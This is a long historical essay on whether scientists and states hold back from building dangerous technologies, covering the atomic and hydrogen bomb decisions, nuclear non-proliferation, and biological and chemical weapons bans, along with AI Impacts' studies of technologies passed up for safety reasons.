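When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*, Kowarski remembers the earlier exchange of papers with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication". American journals continued to publish fission research. Szilard asked a government committee to arrange some secrecy and suggested extra pay for young physicists who would lose publications as a result. In April 1940, an admiral who attended the committee as an observer told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they liked.

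By February 1940 Szilard had finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He then wanted to keep secret a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and they had found that carbon absorbs hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but he withheld it when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

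German physicists measured carbon for themselves later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication as well.

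In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's route without realizing that it was relevant to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a National Academy of Sciences committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest privately, promising that they would eventually be published under their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part, and the United States would not enter the war for well over a year.

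Breit's arrangement resembled the one that had failed in 1939, and it too protected scientists' credit for their work. But by 1940 the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship six months earlier. The censors also no longer needed the cooperation of a competitor in Paris, and a small number of editors could stop almost every American paper.

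Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. A stronger claim is hard to support, because a working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a bomb. The episode shows that competing scientists can hold back results they badly want to publish. But this was the sort of restraint that helps one side win a race, since it limited what the enemy could learn while Szilard urged Washington to pay for the research.

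### Fear of a German lead

Szilard also responded to the danger by warning the American government. He and his fellow refugees Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller approached Albert Einstein, and Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to sign. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Alexander Sachs delivered it to President Roosevelt in October 1939. The letter drew Roosevelt's attention to the bomb but did not start a crash programme. The government set up the committee that later left censorship to the physicists, but the committee did very little for months.

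American fear of Germany was strongest in the middle of 1942, when the project moved from research towards production. In June, Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, wrote that German fission bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence reports to support this, and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and knew as much. That assumption was reasonable, but the alarm also helped him get more support for the project. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in many countries understood beforehand that the bomb might have enormous consequences, and tried to build it anyway.

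The German authorities judged that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody was likely to finish one during the war, so they kept their research small. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* calls the race with Germany a mistake that sped up the bomb, and makes a similar argument about the supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the 1950s. The claim about Germany seems right for 1942 and after, but less so for the first years of the war, when the two countries were at a similar point. It also suggests that believing a rival is racing can speed a project up even when the rival isn't.

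### The rival disappears

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had early signs that Germany might not be competing. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not treat this as final while reports of German uranium remained unexplained. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

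Groves had also sent out the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out what German physicists had done. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from captured documents that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later calling the documents irrefutable. At the time he was less sure and wanted to see more of Germany, and Groves was not satisfied until the spring of 1945.

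Work did not slow during those months, as it should have if fear of Germany had been the only thing keeping the project going. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave over it. In 1939, his first reaction to the idea of a bomb, quoted in The Independent, was to put it out of his mind, but he kept fearing that somebody else would build one. He then persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which Rotblat says he never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

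Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* (1985) that at a dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since the Soviet Union was then an ally and was doing most of the fighting against Germany. He also reasoned that Germany could hardly be ahead if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long. Still, he stayed for most of the year because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he heard at the end of 1944 that they had given up, he resigned. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the file was false, but they made him agree not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

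Rotblat later asked his colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the calculations were right and were willing to leave the argument over the bomb's use until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. A third group agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were a minority and that most scientists had no moral worries about the work.

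His account is limited as evidence. He wrote it forty years later, some of the conversations took place long after the war, and nobody surveyed the laboratory. Many of his colleagues may also not have known what he knew. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists wrote that they had lived in constant apprehension of German progress "to the last day of the European war". For them the German threat ended in May 1945, only ten weeks before the test. So it would be unfair to assume that everyone who stayed through the winter did not care whether Germany had a bomb.

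That excuse doesn't cover the leaders of the project, who knew more. One explanation is momentum. They had spent a great deal of money, and if they had stopped, they would have had to justify it to Congress with nothing to show for it. Another is the war with Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told Roosevelt as early as 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. Japan was not a serious competitor for the bomb, so this motive has little to do with a technological race.

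Rivalry could still explain why the project continued if the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival. Groves's remark supports this explanation, but Rotblat admitted that he might not have the exact words, and one general's view does not establish government policy. Finding a new rival whenever an old one drops out would also make the theory too easy to defend. The evidence best fits a mix of motives. Belief in a German rival started the project and made it urgent, so the claim that rivalry speeds development holds for those years, but finishing the bomb did not require a competitor.

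The project offers less evidence on how rivalry affects safety. Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues believed they were in a race, but they still did the calculations and found this very improbable. Some of them worried until after the test. Without a war they might have waited for better calculations, but there is no comparable project without a rival from which to estimate how much longer they would have taken.

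### The appeals of 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to his staff in Chicago. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how a group under the physicist James Franck then wrote a reply, finishing it on 11 June.

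Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could then offer to renounce the weapon if others would join in supervising it. They thought that no great power wanted a nuclear war and that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of an agreement to prevent one. This describes a stag hunt. They feared that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement.

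Franck and colleagues also argued that, even if an agreement was hopeless, the United States should want to delay an arms race, because American factories would be able to produce a large stockpile in five or six years. Using the bomb would start the race by proving that it worked, whereas rivals who had to guess would join more slowly. Once rivals had seen a demonstration, Franck and colleagues expected them to make up the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test.

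The two arguments conflict somewhat. A public demonstration on an island would also tell every rival that the bomb worked, so the delay the Franck Report recommended to pessimists would have meant showing it to nobody. The proposal failed anyway. Franck took the report to Washington, but the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier view on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's group, tried again with a petition. In the cover letter to an early version, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he argued that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse than the ordinary Germans whom people blamed for keeping silent about Nazi crimes. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final text on 17 July, the day after the first test. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to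 use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse them, the petition asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

Groves held the petition until August, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Officials later drew up lists that classified the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation.

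Both documents concerned what the government should do with a finished weapon, and both came weeks before it was used. Neither asked anyone to stop building the bomb, and Franck and colleagues acknowledged that scientists had started the work themselves, out of fear of Germany. The appeals are evidence that scientists had little influence over the bomb by the summer of 1945, but they can't show what would have happened if the same people had refused to work on it in 1942.

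### Did the German physicists hold back?

Germany could be an example of restraint if its physicists had known how to build a bomb and chosen not to, as some of them later claimed. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. After the news of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the others that they had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), the journalist Thomas Powers argued at length that Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, had quietly kept it from growing by stressing the difficulties to officials.

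The same recordings are the best evidence against this. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces the prisoners' first reactions of disbelief. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium, was told it had not, and decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some amateur in America had fooled the authorities. Weizsäcker also doubted that it involved uranium. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, refused to believe that the Americans could have produced enough of a new element in a reactor.

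If the physicists had hidden a workable method from Hitler, they would probably have been less astonished. Their disbelief doesn't prove that they lacked one, since they might have understood the principle of a bomb and still thought the factories impossible to build in wartime. But that would weaken the claim that they refused on moral grounds, because someone who thinks a weapon is out of reach gives up little by not building it. The mistake about carbon is further evidence of failure rather than refusal.

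A mixed account is possible. Heisenberg and his colleagues may have been glad that the job looked too big and pressed for money less eagerly than Compton did. Officials then made the decision on practical grounds. Either way, Germany adds very little to the evidence that restraint works.

### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. Its explosive power has no natural upper limit, because designers can keep adding cheap fuel. Teller had wanted to build one since the early 1940s. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could at most delay it by some years.

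The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the hydrogen bomb a matter of policy. Teller, Lawrence and several other scientists, along with some politicians and officials, pressed for the fastest possible programme. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee, and all its members had led major wartime projects. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

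These advisers supported work on nuclear weapons other than the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more fissile material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. It judged that a concerted effort would more likely than not produce the Super within five years, but its members unanimously opposed making that effort. They hoped nobody would develop the weapon and did not want the United States to go first.

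Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority statement that called for an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that a single Super would devastate a vast area, so using it would mean choosing to kill huge numbers of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also worried about global radioactivity from even a few explosions. They answered the argument from rivalry by saying that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They thought holding back would set an example and might limit how destructive wars could become.

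The majority in effect disagreed with the programme's supporters about how much a country would lose by being the only one without a Super. If ordinary atomic bombs already deter an attack, it loses little, and holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Supporters thought that forgoing the Super would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

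Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate, more strongly worded statement that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to declare that starting to develop the weapon was wrong and to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. They argued that a pledge might work even without inspectors, because a country could not finish the weapon without testing it and others could probably detect a test. If a country cheated, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. The main report says that Fermi and Rabi made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response, but their statement is vaguer. It says only that the invitation should come "at the same time" as the declaration.

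Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, where he was challenged over the majority's "never". He said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The government's lawyer then read him the sentence that the United States should never produce a Super. Oppenheimer agreed that he had signed it and that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

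Most of the commissioners sided with the committee, but they told the president that the decision was too large for them, as the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the country would go ahead. He overruled his official scientific advisers, but other eminent scientists supported him. Several scientists who had opposed the programme, including Fermi, later worked on it.

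### What would waiting have cost?

The main tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | Test | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet Union | Joe 1 | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| Spring 1951 | United States | George and Item | Experiments with small amounts of fusion |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | First large fusion explosion, 10 megatons; too unwieldy to use as a weapon |
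| November 1952 | United States | King | Very large ordinary atomic bomb, 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | Partly fusion, a few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Fusion bomb that aircraft could carry, 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet Super | Fusion bomb of a few megatons |

The committee underestimated how quickly the United States and the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. It gave the Americans a better than even chance of success within five years, but they tested Mike after three. It was unsure whether the Soviets could build one within a decade, and they did it in six years.

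Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reexamined the decision after the government declassified the report in 1974. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he asks how much danger the United States would have faced if it had taken the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its ordinary atomic bombs.

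In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets still test their Super in November 1955, as they did. The United States starts a crash programme after Joe 4 in August 1953, having recognised at once that the test was partly thermonuclear. The real programme took about two years and nine months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At that pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have produced a test in the spring of 1956, though York thinks better computers and the earlier fusion experiments could have brought an American Super as early as September 1955. At worst, the Soviets would have been a few months ahead. Turning a successful test into a large stock of weapons usually takes years, and America had more production capacity. In the meantime it would have had a large arsenal of atomic bombs, including King, which was at least about as powerful as Joe 4.

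York thinks it more likely that the Soviets would have taken longer, until 1957 or 1958. Without the American Mike test, they would not have known that a much better design existed, or had the clues that the test's fallout may have given them about how it worked. In that case, an American Super would still have come first.

York's argument is persuasive on the military balance but weaker on the timing. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the successful design in 1951, during the final calculations for the George test, which was part of the programme the committee opposed. If nobody had been preparing that test, the idea might have come later, and York can't know by how much. He also had hindsight, whereas Truman couldn't have known in January 1950 that the Soviets were almost six years from a Super, and the committee's own estimate gave him no guarantee.

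York also saw a small chance of a much better outcome. Delay might have carried the decision past the death of Stalin, to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought that its value justified some risk. (The two governments did stop testing for a time in 1958, after both had the weapon.)

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from developing it. He argued that they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have gone ahead in either case. Sakharov was in his twenties at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so he was inferring how the leadership would have reacted. But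 the dates support him, since York himself notes that the Soviets gave their own programme high priority at about the same time as the Americans, in late 1949 or early 1950.

York and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to. York's two detailed cases assume that the Soviets go on building, and he argues that the United States could have tolerated this. Sakharov's judgement counts against the majority's hope of setting an example and makes York's best outcome less likely. It leaves open whether the Fermi and Rabi proposal would have worked, because under a test ban each side could have checked for tests instead of relying only on the other's good intentions. Nobody offered Stalin such a ban, and Sakharov's description of Stalin's government suggests that it would have refused or tried to cheat.

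The hydrogen bomb provides the clearest support for the claim that rivalry speeds up development. Seven years of low-priority theory had produced no practical result, but after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, an American programme exploded a 10-megaton device in a little over three years. There is no comparable evidence on whether the rush made the work more careless. The case also shows that fear of a rival can override advice to hold back, even when the advisers are unanimous and have explained why the rival's weapon would not be decisive. Because Truman never tried restraint, the case can't show that a country which holds back must fail. Teller's 1945 prediction allowed for a delay of some years, and on York's dates the committee's advice might have achieved roughly that.

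## Why did many states forgo weapons they could have built?

Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but other governments have held back on weapons within their reach. About two thirds of the states that looked into building an atomic bomb never got one. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. By July 2023, the eight states that had declared stocks of chemical weapons had destroyed what they declared. The usual explanation for these decisions is that the weapons weren't worth much to the states that gave them up.

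### Kennedy's forecast

During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). As president, he told reporters in March 1963 that he was haunted by the thought of 10 nuclear powers by 1970, and that he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or even 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

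| Date | Kennedy's number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 (said in 1960) | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 (said in 1963) | 6, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 (said in 1963) | 7, counting India, which tested a device in 1974 |

Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

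The comparison makes restraint look a little better than it should. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound large. He also said that the bomb would spread "unless we are successful", and the effort partly succeeded when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August.

What states did is better evidence. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. An announcement of the paper by its co-publisher gives 16 programmes instead of 17. One of the ten countries that acquired weapons, South Africa, later dismantled them. The totals depend on how researchers define the stages. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the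 path to the bomb into three stages, while *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) uses two, a production programme and then possession.

Programmes that ended at an early stage are the weakest evidence of restraint, because a government that commissioned a study and lost interest gave up much less than one that was about to produce plutonium. Some governments didn't choose to stop. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled the rest of Iraq's programme after it lost the war of 1991. But these counts may largely miss the states that were best equipped to build weapons and didn't. Canada supported the wartime American programme, as Wellerstein notes in his history of proliferation, and never built a bomb of its own.

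### Protection and pressure

Many countries that could have built the bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection. In their 2014 introduction to a set of statistical studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report that such guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build its own weapons. The stag hunt set out earlier shows why. In that game, a state whose rival builds gets 1 for holding back and 2 for building. If an ally's protection raises the 1 to 2, holding back is at least as good as building whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma the same promise wouldn't be enough, because a state whose rival holds back would still gain by building.

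An ally's promise of protection doesn't always stop a state from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France both built them while members of NATO, and French leaders openly doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

The United States also pressed its allies not to build nuclear weapons. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after American officials made clear that the alliance was at stake. The United States made Taiwan stop suspect work in the 1970s and again in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected to the Americans. Both governments depended on Washington for their survival, so they took the threats seriously. Ordinary sanctions have worked less well on states with less to lose, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which built their bombs despite them.

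Attempts to deny states the means to build nuclear weapons had mixed results. During the Second World War, American officials tried to secure the rights to all significant known uranium deposits, according to Wellerstein, but uranium turned out to be common. Civil nuclear power gives a country trained people and sometimes material, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that it seldom leads to a bomb. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a finding that technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, raises the chance that a country will seek weapons.

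Nobody has ranked these causes with much confidence. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* tested 31 factors that earlier studies had treated as important. Few explained the pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. This isn't surprising, because scholars have proposed about three times as many causes as there have been nuclear states.

### Sweden and South Africa

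Sweden is a useful case because it stayed out of NATO and no treaty obliged anyone to defend it. It had its own uranium, and its defence research institute had studied atomic weapons since 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire them. Planners later considered a force of about 100 small weapons for use against a Soviet invasion.

Sweden's governing Social Democrats disagreed among themselves. The party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had at first leaned towards building it, but he put off the decision. From 1958, official policy was to fund research only on protection against nuclear weapons, but researchers interpreted this limit broadly enough to keep open the option of building them.

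Over the next ten years the case for a Swedish bomb got weaker. Officers realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Strategists worried that a few Swedish bombs would attract a Soviet nuclear attack that the country might otherwise escape. Cheap American reactor fuel, supplied on condition that nobody used it for weapons, undercut the plan for domestic reactors that could also make plutonium. Swedish leaders also had some reason to expect American help in a war, although nobody had promised it. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and ended the research.

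Sweden could probably have built the bomb, knew it, and decided against it, so it counts as restraint by a fairly strict standard. It postponed the decision until few people wanted the weapon. Swedes who opposed the bomb on moral grounds helped to win that delay in the 1950s, when the generals were keen to have it. By 1968 cost and strategy were also reasons not to build it.

South Africa went further and built six bombs, with a seventh unfinished. Its government felt threatened by Soviet-backed forces in the region, including Cuban troops in Angola, and hoped that revealing the bomb in a crisis would bring the West to its aid. F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled after he became president in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. IAEA inspectors checked the production records and found no sign that any bombs were missing.

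De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. He also said they stood in the way of better relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that his government also didn't want to leave them to a future government led by the African National Congress. In 1977, after a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, foreign pressure stopped the test, but work on the bomb continued. Pressure seems to have had more effect once the threat had faded and South Africa wanted to end its isolation.

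*Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021), which compares South Africa and Egypt with France and Pakistan, concludes that none of the standard explanations is enough by itself. The effect of norms is particularly hard to isolate. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, commits them to pursue disarmament, and bans other members from acquiring any. An essay excerpted by the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out, as did six other states, some of which had active weapons programmes. But the treaty gave governments such as Sweden's a respectable way to rule out weapons they had already mostly decided against.

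### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins (poisons that living things produce) the following February. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

Nixon warned of epidemics that nobody could control, but his advisers also gave him military reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, the weather can carry them the wrong way, and they may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries, which could learn how to make it from American work.

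The biological weapons worked. In the 1960s the army had sprayed agents from aircraft over the Pacific, and the results suggested that a single plane could infect people across a very large area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the programme, but Nixon gave it up because he judged that he had better weapons and that the country would be safer if fewer states had this kind.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the American decision into a general ban but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people.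 Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The American halt lasted even though the main rival, the Soviet Union, was cheating on an enormous scale. There is no public evidence that the United States went back to making biological weapons, although in 2001 journalists revealed secret defensive projects that critics thought came close to breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union gained no known decisive advantage from its programme. It kept the weapons secret, so they couldn't deter anybody, and it never used them against the United States. They might have done terrible damage in a war between the two countries, but an American stock of biological weapons would have added little to the threat of nuclear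 retaliation. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had made a similar argument, that the United States could already retaliate effectively with atomic bombs.

The Soviet side also shows that an honest promise achieves little if nobody can check it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons programme. Soviet scientists had kept racing against a rival that had dropped out two decades earlier. American inspections in Russia would have exposed the Soviet cheating, and letting Soviet inspectors into Maryland might also have removed one of the reasons for it.

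The programme also offers evidence on whether rivalry makes a technology less safe. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The authorities blamed tainted meat. According to Alibek, workers had failed to replace an air filter. Haste may have contributed, but secrecy looks at least as important, because nobody outside the plant could complain about its precautions.

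### Inspecting chemical weapons

In 1969 Nixon unilaterally halted the production of both biological and chemical weapons, but only the biological halt lasted. The Reagan administration resumed chemical weapons production in 1987, citing the large Soviet stockpile. American commanders took chemical weapons more seriously than biological ones because they expected to face chemical attacks on a European battlefield.

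An agreement with inspections succeeded where the unilateral halt had failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes, including some 40,000 held by Russia and 28,000 by the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, each years later than originally scheduled.

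But inspectors can only verify the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed hundreds of people (over 1,400 by the American estimate). It handed over about 1,300 tonnes and kept some back. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock. The United States has since accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine and the Sudanese government of using chemical weapons in its civil war. All these governments deny the accusations. The convention lets a member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member has done so.

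Even if all the accusations are true, the quantities of chemical weapons involved are tiny compared with Cold War stockpiles. The ban has done much more to remove the means of large-scale chemical war than to stop governments from poisoning people who can't retaliate.

### Passing up valuable technologies

Examples of restraint may be easier to find outside weapons. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could, and that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, such as human cloning, gene drives and fracking. She notes that American regulators banned human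 trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

Grace's colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked more closely at three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of what was at stake:

| Technology | Value passed up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
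| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards discouraged them |

AI Impacts' companion piece, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, finds that social norms work best when regulators can enforce them. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusing. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Countries that built fewer reactors learned less about building them cheaply, and the high price became another reason not to build. But norms can break quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than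 twentyfold within two years.

The piece's own main reason for doubt is that it's unclear who would have made the money. A drug company that tested a vaccine faster might have saved thousands of lives without earning much more, so perhaps no particular firm passed up a fortune, even though society did.

These cases are also hard to apply to rivalry because none of the three involves a competitor who becomes dangerous by going ahead. When Italy closed its reactors and France didn't, Italians paid more for electricity but had no reason to fear a French attack. AI Impacts lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as plausible cases that it hasn't investigated, and many of them might not qualify. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody gave up a large benefit out of concern for harm to others, whereas a government that drops a weapon because it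 makes the country a target is protecting itself.

### Do states give up only what they don't need?

Grace includes weapons in her list and adds in brackets that maybe they just aren't useful. Sceptics of restraint are more confident of this. They think states give up weapons only when the weapons are of little use to them, regardless of treaties or moral scruples.

The argument that states give up weapons of little use can easily become circular, if the only proof that a weapon was of little use is that a state gave it up. A fair test looks at how useful people thought the weapon was beforehand. South Africa fits the argument well, because the threat that had justified its bombs was gone. Chemical weapons fit too, because they are less effective against soldiers who have masks and can retaliate than against defenceless villagers. The heavily armed states destroyed theirs, while Syria went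 on using its own.

Usefulness is a weaker explanation for decisions about biological weapons. The American and Soviet governments both had huge nuclear arsenals and knew roughly the same facts about germs, but the Americans gave up biological weapons while the Soviets employed thousands of people to work on them. The weapons' usefulness can't explain both decisions. Sweden's case is also hard for the sceptics to explain, because its military leaders wanted the bomb for years and changed their minds during a delay that the bomb's opponents had helped cause.

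Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the argument that states give up weapons they consider useless, since hardly anyone thinks the bomb is useless. A weaker version of the argument works better: states give up weapons when something else, such as an ally or another weapon, serves the same purpose, or when the threat goes away. Almost every case in this section fits that version. It is also less gloomy, because governments can sometimes provide the substitute.

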